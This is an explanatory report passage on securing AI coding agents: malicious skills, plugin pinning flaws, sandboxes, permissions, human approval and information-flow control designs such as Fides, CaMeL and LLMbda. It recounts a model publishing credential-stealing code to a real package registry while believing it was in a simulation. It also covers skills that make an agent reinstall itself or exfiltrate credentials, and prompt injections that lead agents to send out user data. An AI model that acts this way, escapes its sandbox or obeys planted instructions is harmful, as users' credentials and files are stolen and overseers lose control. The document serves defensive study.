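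Not every install led to a theft. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received harmless text, at least until they updated it. After that date, an agent that never had to set up Paperclip had little reason to open the malicious document. But the install total leaves out copies that spread through other repositories, and Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

The campaign is better corroborated than AIR's figures. Amazon's scanning service and an independent researcher reported the related packages, and the two platforms removed the skills. Zenity ran the skills in isolation and observed them collecting credentials. Zenity too has a commercial interest, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes, but its account is not the only evidence for the central facts.

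Removing a skill from the registry does not remove it from users' machines. Users must delete installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August 2026. Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills, some of which made deletion harder. The Next Web describes one that instructed the agent to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour, so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another replaced one of Claude's built-in skills with an imitation without notifying the user.

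### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A marketplace can guard against later changes by *pinning* a plugin to the version someone reviewed. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the files in a repository. In September 2026, AIR reported that four widely used coding agents could install different code while indicating that they had installed the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

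The agents asked Git for the plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked what they received, so anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return other files. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is for the agent to check which version it has after fetching the code and stop if that differs from the pin.

The attacker could be a plugin's original author or someone who had stolen the maintainer's password or taken over the repository. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest, and AIR argues that no marketplace could fully fix the problem because the agent does the fetching. Users did not have to click anything. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so malicious code could replace a harmless plugin a user had already installed.

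AIR told the vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account of their responses with public information on 27 September:

| Agent | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | The release notes, dated 16 June, do not mention the fix |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes a check on plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix reported | No sign of a new check in the list of changes |
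| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to another in June |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue that many companies use to decide which updates are urgent. A company that relied on Anthropic's release notes would not have known that version 2.1.179 fixed a security flaw.

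The fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real, and OpenAI's public description of its change matches AIR's explanation. AIR's statement that millions of agents were vulnerable is an estimate of how many could have been attacked, not a count of attacks.

A working pin would have helped with only one of the two earlier cases. Users who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would not have received the harmful instructions added on 11 July. Pinning AIR's landing-page skill would have preserved the link, but AIR could still have changed the page it led to.

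### Packages that the agent chooses

Coding agents can also bring in a stranger's code through the software packages they routinely suggest and install, even without a skill or plugin. In a case that Trent attributes to the security company Mandiant, an attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant then recommended a malicious PyPI package, which stole access tokens, repository secrets and source code after someone installed it. The attacker then used a worm, a program that copies itself, which spread through about 100 of the company's repositories.

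Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for an agent to install the package.

The remote author can also be another agent. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and the setup instructions mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote one containing code to steal credentials and published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It sent out the credentials of one of them, a security company's scanner. The model's reasoning had included the point that publishing real malware would be inappropriate, but the model continued because it believed it was still in a simulation.

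### How common are malicious skills?

Published estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of about 100:

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk, February 2026 | Skills for OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor | 13% had a critical security flaw |
| Bitdefender, February 2026 | Early skills for OpenClaw | About 17% carried malicious code or instructions |
| A later study described by Trent | Nearly 100,000 skills | 157 confirmed as malicious, or about 0.16% |

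The surveys measured different things. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools, counted critical flaws, which a skill can have even if its author meant no harm. According to Trent, Snyk's category included exposed secrets as well as malware. Snyk also reported in its headline that 36% of skills contained prompt injection, whereas Trent says that more than a third had a security flaw of any kind. The 36% figure therefore does not reliably show how many authors intended harm.

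Bitdefender looked for malicious content, but its sample came from the first few weeks of the OpenClaw platform, according to Unit 42. In a new marketplace, a few attackers can account for a large share of the skills by uploading many of them. The largest study counted only confirmed cases, so its figure is more likely to be too low. One attacker was responsible for more than half of those cases, using a template to imitate known brands. Automated scanners would not easily settle how common malicious skills are, since The Hacker News reports that they often disagree about the same skills.

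The share of malicious skills is also different from a user's chance of installing one. Zenity's case involved a small family of skills near the top of a popularity list, which would be a tiny share of a survey of 100,000 skills. A user's risk could be much higher than 0.16% if they pick skills by install count, or much lower if they use only skills written by colleagues.

An agent that loads a malicious skill may well follow its instructions. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 harmful skill files on two coding agents. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that the attacks succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of cases on Gemini CLI and in 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. Shaikh and Montaruli's malicious tool servers succeeded in 22.9% of runs. The two tests used different models and different definitions of success, so the gap does not prove that skills are more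 dangerous than tool servers, but it is consistent with agents giving an installed skill more authority than a tool's description.

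## How far do sandboxes, permissions and approval limit exposure?

An agent's owner can assume that some received instructions will be hostile and that the agent will follow them, and then limit what they can reach. The common mechanisms differ in which harms they prevent:

| Mechanism | Blocks reading? | Blocks modifying? | Blocks transmitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Yes, for files left outside | Yes, outside the workspace | Only if it also cuts the network |
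| Network restriction | No | Only on remote systems | Yes, to unapproved destinations |
| Permissions limited to the task | Yes, for data the task does not need | Yes, if access is read-only | Yes, if the agent has no tool for sending |
| Credential isolation | Only the credentials themselves | No | Only the credentials themselves |
| Signing and pinning | No | No | No |
| Human approval | If the person refuses | If the person refuses | If the person refuses |

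### Running code in isolation

The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox's boundary, so text that persuades the agent cannot change it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several designs. The Claude website runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's machine. It lets code read files but write only inside the workspace, and it blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that sees only the folders the user has selected. Each folder can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletions.

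Claude Code's sandbox permits reading files, so it relies on the network block to keep private files from being sent out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out the user's login keys if there were no network limit, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file limit.

Sandboxes often fail because of how developers set them up. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. In both, the testers ran code in a poorly isolated container that could connect freely to outside servers. One container could also open stored copies of other customers' repositories. The other kept files between sessions, so one user might have found another's data.

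Restricting what code can do within a program is also difficult. One of the products allowed only approved commands, but some of those could start other commands. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, found a similar gap in a restricted Python interpreter. Once a developer permitted some popular data-analysis libraries, an agent could use them to read and write files.

### Restricting network destinations

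A strict network policy denies every connection except those on an approved list. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent reach only an internal gateway, the language model and the service that looks up internet names. Code sandboxes usually get no outside access. Name lookup leaves a small gap because a program can send data out inside the name it looks up. Some proxies also inspect each request. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) checks the server, path and type of each request, and some Avalon-M1 environments allow model downloads but block datasets.

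A rule limiting an agent's internet access may not cover services on the agent's own computer. In June 2026, Microsoft described such a flaw, called AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building multi-agent systems. One of AutoGen Studio's local services could start other programs. It accepted connections only from the same computer, but that included connections from a browser the agent was running there. If the agent opened a hostile web page, the page could connect to the service and make it run a program with the developer's permissions. The service did not require a login, even if the developer had turned logins on.

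AutoGen Studio's maintainers fixed the flaw by extending the login check to this service and no longer letting a connection specify which program to start. The affected code was never in a published package, so the flaw exposed only developers who built the software from source during a limited period.

The same weakness could undo a sandbox that blocks the internet but leaves local services open, because code inside the sandbox could use a service outside it to do what the code cannot do itself. Microsoft advises developers to require a login for sensitive local services and to run a browsing agent under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine. Services outside the sandbox can include tool servers. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine for practical reasons, so the virtual machine does not contain them.

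### Granting only the permissions a task needs

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in a project tracker, which needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's needs become clear only when the user states the task, and they can change with the next request.

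Permissions can be limited at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can see, the calls it can make, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and the authority a helper agent inherits. For example, an agent could be allowed to email only one recipient.

Models do not reliably choose narrow permissions for themselves. They often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure, according to research cited in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Another study, described in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), found that leading models omitted permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it did not need. Sometimes a task has no single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026)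 found pairs of permissions in Microsoft's catalogue where either one was enough for a task and neither was narrower than the other.

An agent can stay within well-chosen permissions and still do more than its user asked. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that had done this.

### A city and a date from a calendar

Suppose an agent downloads a routine that prepares weather requests for a user's trips. The routine needs a city and a date from the user's calendar. The agent then sends its answer to a weather service, which belongs to the routine's author. How much the author can learn depends on what the routine can reach:

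| Access | What can leak |
|---|---|
| Whole calendar, with network access | Every entry, to any server |
| Whole calendar, without network access | Whatever fits in the answer, to the weather service |
| Only the city and date, without network access | The city and date, to the weather service |

Without network access, the routine can still hide information in its answer. If the agent accepts free text, the answer could contain whole calendar entries. A strict format leaves much less room. With 1,000 possible cities and 365 possible dates, one answer can carry at most:

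log₂(1,000 × 365) ≈ 18.5 bits

That is enough to answer 18 yes-or-no questions about the calendar, such as whether the user has a hospital appointment next week. Like Lampson's restricted bill, the format reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. The user might notice a forecast for the wrong city, but a routine that runs daily has many chances to send a few bits.

If the routine receives only the city and date, it cannot reveal any other entry, however its author wrote it. Those two fields may still be sensitive, since they show when the user will be away from home. With network access, the routine could also send them to other servers.

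Something the user trusts has to pick out the two fields, and existing services may not offer a way to share only those. According to Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, Google Calendar lets an app see either when the user is busy, which leaves out the city, or the full events, which reveal too much. Their program runs on the user's device, fetches the full data and passes on only the fields an app has declared. They estimated from app descriptions that 50 of 62 apps using Google data requested more access than necessary. Narrower access need not make programming harder, as 18 students acting as developers took an average of 9.1 minutes per task with OAuthHub and 18.0 minutes with the conventional method.

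### Misusing a channel the task requires

A sandbox can block a channel, but it cannot distinguish proper from improper use of a channel it leaves open. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, so the data got out even though, in Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly".

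Anthropic concluded that approving an address lets a program do anything possible there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. It added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes only requests carrying that session's own token, so an upload with an attacker's key now fails.

A narrower rule worked here because the improper request used a different key from a proper one, but in the calendar example there may be no such difference. A request for the weather in Lisbon goes to the right service in the right format, whether Lisbon is the user's destination or a code for a hospital appointment. To tell these apart, the system would have to know which data the routine used to produce the answer, which information-flow control tracks.

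### Keeping credentials out of reach

Code cannot steal a password or access key that never enters its environment. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the virtual machine a more limited token that can be revoked separately. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which tool servers hold the credentials and the agent sends requests to those servers through a gateway. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials.

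In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste ordinary-looking instructions into Claude Code. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that check whether an action matches the user's wishes could not help, because the instructions had come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network destinations would have stopped the theft.

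Isolation stops an attacker from stealing a credential and using it later, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the access that the credential provides. For example, if a tool server opens the user's mailbox for the agent, an agent following hostile instructions can still request the mail from that server.

### Signing and pinning reviewed code

Signing code and pinning it to a reviewed version can stop an attacker from substituting different code, but neither limits what the approved code can do.

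Christodorescu and colleagues describe a comparable check in browsers, which confirms that a script a website loads from another company has not changed since the site's developer approved it. They point out that agents lack this kind of protection, partly because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from.

Pinning fails if the agent never compares the code with the pin, as in Plugin4Shell, or if the reviewed text links to a page that later changes. According to Anthropic, it also works poorly for remote tools, whose operators can change them after installation. Anthropic adds that reviewing a tool does not check the data it returns. A reviewed connection to GitHub can still deliver a file containing hostile instructions.

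### Asking a person to approve

Approval could block any harmful action, but people who see many requests stop reading them closely. Claude Code originally required approval before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence that users are careless.

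Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The experiment supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic evaluation, found that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

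People outside the software industry also approve many unnecessary actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first wrote their own rules blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for most categories and then approved the requests. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 12 of 34 people who reviewed every action agreed, as did 17 of the 23 rule-writers who saw the request. The groups were not fully comparable, because Yan later recruited more participants only for the group that wrote rules.

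Approval may offer little protection if users automate it or if requests leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on files. In one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report so that the agent could read them but the person approving its work could not.

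Asking users for approval less often may help. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because code could run within the sandbox's limits without asking. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this approach is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

### Current guidance and measured costs

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, advises against relying on detection alone to stop prompt injections. It recommends fixed limits outside the model that nothing in the model's context can override. For riskier uses, it suggests that no agent have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. For example, an email agent could read mail only from trusted senders or send it only to approved recipients. Developers can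 also offer a directory of vetted tools and test any others in a sandbox before giving them real data.

The guidance supports human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through them. A promising idea is to grant each permission only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards, but the guidance treats this as an open problem. The approach would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

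Restrictions also make agents less successful and more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions. Under the strictest policy, agents could contact only approved internet domains, could not change most system files and had no administrator powers. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

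Seven tasks were impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents blocked by the policy rarely gave up early and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Successful runs took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

Most of the drop in success came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. An organisation could therefore estimate how much its own restrictions would reduce success by first running known solutions under them. Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether their policy stopped attacks. The policy's file rules prevented only changes, so an agent could still read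 any file its user account could open.

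## Can information-flow control protect an agent built on a language model?

Information-flow control can stop an agent from acting on hostile text even after the text has altered the model's output, because ordinary code outside the model checks labels before each action. However, the agent completes fewer tasks, and the protection is hardest to maintain when the agent's job is to follow a stranger's instructions.

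### How a model spreads labels

In an ordinary program, a tracker can see which inputs went into each result. If a line of code adds two numbers, the sum takes its label from those two numbers and nothing else. A language model reads its whole context as one stream, and any part of that stream may have shaped any word of the reply. A cautious tracker therefore gives the reply the strictest label of everything in the context:

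label(reply) = label(message 1) ⊔ label(message 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(message n)

Once an agent has read one web page and one salary file, its context stays labeled untrusted and secret. Every later reply inherits both labels, even one about the weather. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the eventual result a label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

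### Fides and the hostile email

Costa, Köpf and their co-authors at Microsoft designed Fides to delay that point. Fides is a planner, the part of an agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. It gives each piece of data one label for its permitted readers and another for whether its source is trusted. The user's request starts out trusted and public. Tools label the data they return, so an email's permitted readers, for example, are its sender and recipients. Before each tool call, a policy engine can apply two rules:

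- *Trusted action:* nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make the call.
- *Permitted flow:* everyone who will receive the data is among its permitted readers.

The example from Costa and colleagues of a project summary for a manager, with one hostile email in the mailbox, shows how the rules work. A simple planner that tracks labels but hides nothing would handle the task like this:

1. The model asks to read the emails. Only the user's request has influenced it so far, so the call goes ahead.
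2. The planner adds the emails to the conversation. Outsiders can write emails, so the conversation becomes untrusted.
3. If the hostile email persuades the model, the model asks to forward the top message to an outside address. The policy engine refuses, because the request came from an untrusted conversation.
4. If the model instead asks to send the summary to the manager, the policy engine refuses that too, for the same reason.

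The mailbox is safe, but the user gets no summary. Fides completes the task by keeping the emails out of the planner's sight:

1. When the emails arrive, Fides stores their untrusted parts in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The conversation stays trusted.
2. The planner asks a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. The summary goes into another variable with an untrusted label.
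3. The planner asks to send that variable to the manager. It has never read the hostile email, so both the decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted.
4. Fides fills in the summary, checks the call and sends the message.

The reader labels need some care here. Suppose the project emails went to the user, the manager and a colleague, while the hostile email went only from the outsider to the user. The permitted readers of a summary of them all are:

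{user, manager, colleague} ∩ {user, outsider} = {user}

The manager is not in this set, so the permitted-flow rule would stop the message. The trusted-action rule would allow it because the user asked for this release. An owner who requires both rules gets stronger protection but would have to approve the summary by hand.

The outsider's hostile email might still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, which the manager would receive. The owner could also require the message text to be trusted, but that would block every summary of outside mail.

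Some tasks depend on the hidden data. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether any email does. The planner could open the variable, but that would make the conversation untrusted. Fides offers a restricted query, which limits the quarantined model's output to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. Fides records the type of answer in the label, and the owner can decide that a yes-or-no answer is safe enough to act on. An attacker who controls the answer controls one bit, or log₂ n bits for a list of n options.

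### What the benchmark measured

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment and used attack text that named the available tools. The table gives results for GPT-4o, with task success averaged over the four environments:

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
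|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 84.3% |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 0 | 41.9% |
| Fides, label checks off | 21 | 60.6% |
| Fides, label checks on | 0 | 50.0% |

Hiding data is not enough, because the planner can open a variable that contains hostile text. The checks stop the attacks, and hiding data lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks alone would block. On travel tasks, however, Fides completed 41%, while the simpler planner with checks completed 73%, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides completed 68%.

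The finding of zero successful attacks depends on two choices by Costa and colleagues. First, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three attacks as successful against Fides with its checks on, and they removed these by hand. Some of the removed attacks had sent messages that the policy allowed. Second, they labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, so the experiment could not show what happens when an attacker writes in a field that the owner has labelled as trusted.

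### What taint tracking can guarantee

Taint tracking, which carries labels along with data as an agent runs, can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data with the same public part but different secrets, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Explicit secrecy requires:

If d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

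Because the same g appears on both sides, the definition tests whether different secrets would change the public results of the same steps, but not whether they would lead the agent to take different steps. The protein laboratory's reply would satisfy the definition, because only the decision to send that reply reveals the secret.

Noninterference would cover that decision, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents, because an agent that had called a tool that might read secrets could no longer call any tool that might write something public. They note that phone and browser security systems also settle for a weaker guarantee. Taint tracking can also enforce safety properties, such as a ban on sending mail after opening a certain folder. The model does not cover leaks through timing or message sizes.

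### CaMeL: the program comes first

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), is stricter about what the planner may see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete Python program before the agent reads any outside data. A quarantined model processes that data while the program runs. CaMeL's own interpreter executes the program, records where each value came from and checks the owner's policies at every tool call.

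For the email task, the program would read the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the result to the manager. The hostile email can corrupt the summary but cannot add a step that sends mail to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*. Outside data may select a branch already in the program but cannot create a new one.

This inflexibility can reduce task success. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear from the data only after the program was fixed.

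CaMeL's protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. In one test where each agent followed CaMeL's rules, an orchestrator had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the orchestrator included in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hostile instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

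Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a protocol that passes instructions and data between agents separately. In their benchmark of 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new protocol. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The protocol also assumes that a parent agent delegates to child agents that all use it, but a stranger's agent may not use it.

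### When the received text is the protocol

Both designs assume that the user's request determines the steps and that outside text only supplies data. With a protocol document, the outside text determines the steps and the user's request supplies the data. Suppose a stranger sends an agent the weather protocol from Agora's demonstration. CaMeL's planning model must write its program without reading the document, so it has no access to the format the weather service expects. Fides can open the document, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the trusted-action rule blocks the next consequential step. AgentDojo's banking environment has several tasks of this kind, in which the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count Fides's failures on these tasks as intended behaviour.

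*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following helpful instructions it finds along the way, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. DRIFT, a more flexible design that can revise its initial plan, completed 30% to 37% with the three commercial models. Li and colleagues did not test Fides, and they told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which would have been the most obvious remedy.

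That remedy is *endorsement*, which means deliberately relabeling untrusted data as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, an extension of Fides that can ask the user to endorse a document before the planner opens it. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Endorsing a protocol document is riskier, because it gives the remote author control of the plan. It can also remove the protection for secrets. In Prudentia, a tool that sends data may run if either of Fides's two rules is satisfied. After an endorsement the conversation counts as trusted, so the first rule is satisfied and the policy engine doesn't check the recipients. An endorsed weather protocol could require the user's whole calendar, and the policy engine would let the agent send it. Requiring both rules would prevent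 this, but then the user would have to approve sending even a city and a date.

A planner can also undo its own protection by writing a program that is too general. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In a rerun of CaMeL without its policies, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it could carry out almost any instruction, and two attacks succeeded this way.

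A narrower solution is to let outside text influence only certain parts of an action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, treats each field of a tool call separately. An error log may supply the path of the file to repair, once trusted code has checked that the path is valid, but it may not determine the tool, mark the change as approved or cause a second attempt. For the weather protocol, an owner could fix the recipient and the calendar fields and let the document set the format of the request. In 400 coding episodes, agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no case in which outside text gained authority it should not have had. Somebody must still write these rules for every tool, which is difficult when the protocol is new.

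### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces LLMbda, a small programming language with a proved guarantee for any agent written in it. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with operations on conversations. A program can send a prompt and receive a reply, clear the conversation, or fork it to work on a temporary copy.

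Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation, whose label covers everything sent to the model. To read a stranger's web page safely, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, ask its question there and keep only the answer. The answer is labeled untrusted, but the main conversation's label does not change. Fides and CaMeL build this kind of isolation into the agent, while LLMbda lets the programmer decide where to use it.

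A model's reply can also be code, which the interpreter runs immediately. The code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if the conversation was untrusted, everything the code computes is untrusted too. Tools can check labels before they act, so a payment tool can reject an untrusted account number. This also works for code from a remote author, because an owner can label the code untrusted and run it without first understanding it.

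The interpreter also labels the choice of action. Suppose the protein laboratory ran its protocol in LLMbda with its knowledge of protein combinations labelled secret. Any message the program built after testing that knowledge would also be labelled secret, even if it contained only public names. A sending tool that accepts only public data would reject the reply, and the run would stop.

#### What the theorem covers

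Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of what the observer sees at the end of each run. The theorem states that some ω, whose probabilities add up to no more than 1, satisfies the following for every outcome q:

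μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

The probabilities in μ and ν can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a failed check. If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be identical and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise the distance Δ between them has a limit, where div is the probability that a run does not finish:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, for example, the two distributions differ by at most 2%. This limit works poorly for the protein protocol, because the run stops if the proteins combine and continues if they do not. A researcher who can tell that it has stopped still learns the secret. Bijani's type system avoids this leak by rejecting the protocol before it starts.

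By a second theorem, neither endorsement (relabeling untrusted data as trusted) nor an attacker who chooses all the untrusted inputs can cause a secret to reach a public result. Under Prudentia's either-or rule, by contrast, extra trust can permit the release of a secret.

#### What the Lean harness adds

Garby and colleagues wrote both their interpreter and their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Their theorems apply to the interpreter that calls the language model, whereas a proof about a design on paper would not rule out mistakes in the software. A further theorem shows that the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the mathematical definition gives them. They believe it is the first agent harness (the program that runs an agent around a model) with this kind of proof.

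Garby and colleagues illustrate the value of such proofs with two leaks in CaMeL, which has no comparable theorem. CaMeL raises a variable's label when a program changes the variable under a secret condition. If the condition makes the program skip the change, a public variable stays labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals the condition. CaMeL also doesn't track information through the loop that restarts failed programs. Each failure can reveal one bit, so repeated restarts could reveal a whole secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their extension of CaMeL inherits the first leak, but it avoids the second because it does not restart failed programs.

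The Lean proofs assume that the model's replies follow a fixed set of probabilities for each conversation. They do not cover the code that contacts the model over the network. The calculus also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real tool server runs on a computer that someone else controls.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

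| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so the first two results are effectively equal. Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. About two-thirds of the task-attack combinations were easy to resist because the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include.

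In both successful attacks, the agent's task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's planning model is allowed to endorse data when it writes the program, and it had endorsed the file. When the model was not allowed to endorse data, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5). If the user has told the agent to pay whatever the file says, the agent cannot use labels to determine whether a payment request in the file is genuine.

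### How much over-labelling costs

A common objection to all these designs is that labels only ever become stricter, so a long task eventually grinds to a halt. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this effect in simulated teams of agents, without using a language model. They counted the tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one:

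loss = secret-labelled tool calls / all tool calls

Each task had 20 tool calls. With four sensitive calls placed at random in a team of five agents, sending everything through a central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents contact each other directly. The central agent picked up labels from everyone and passed them on. Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Even the best arrangement left some loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification. Their measure is a proxy, since a policy may allow many calls that have a secret label.

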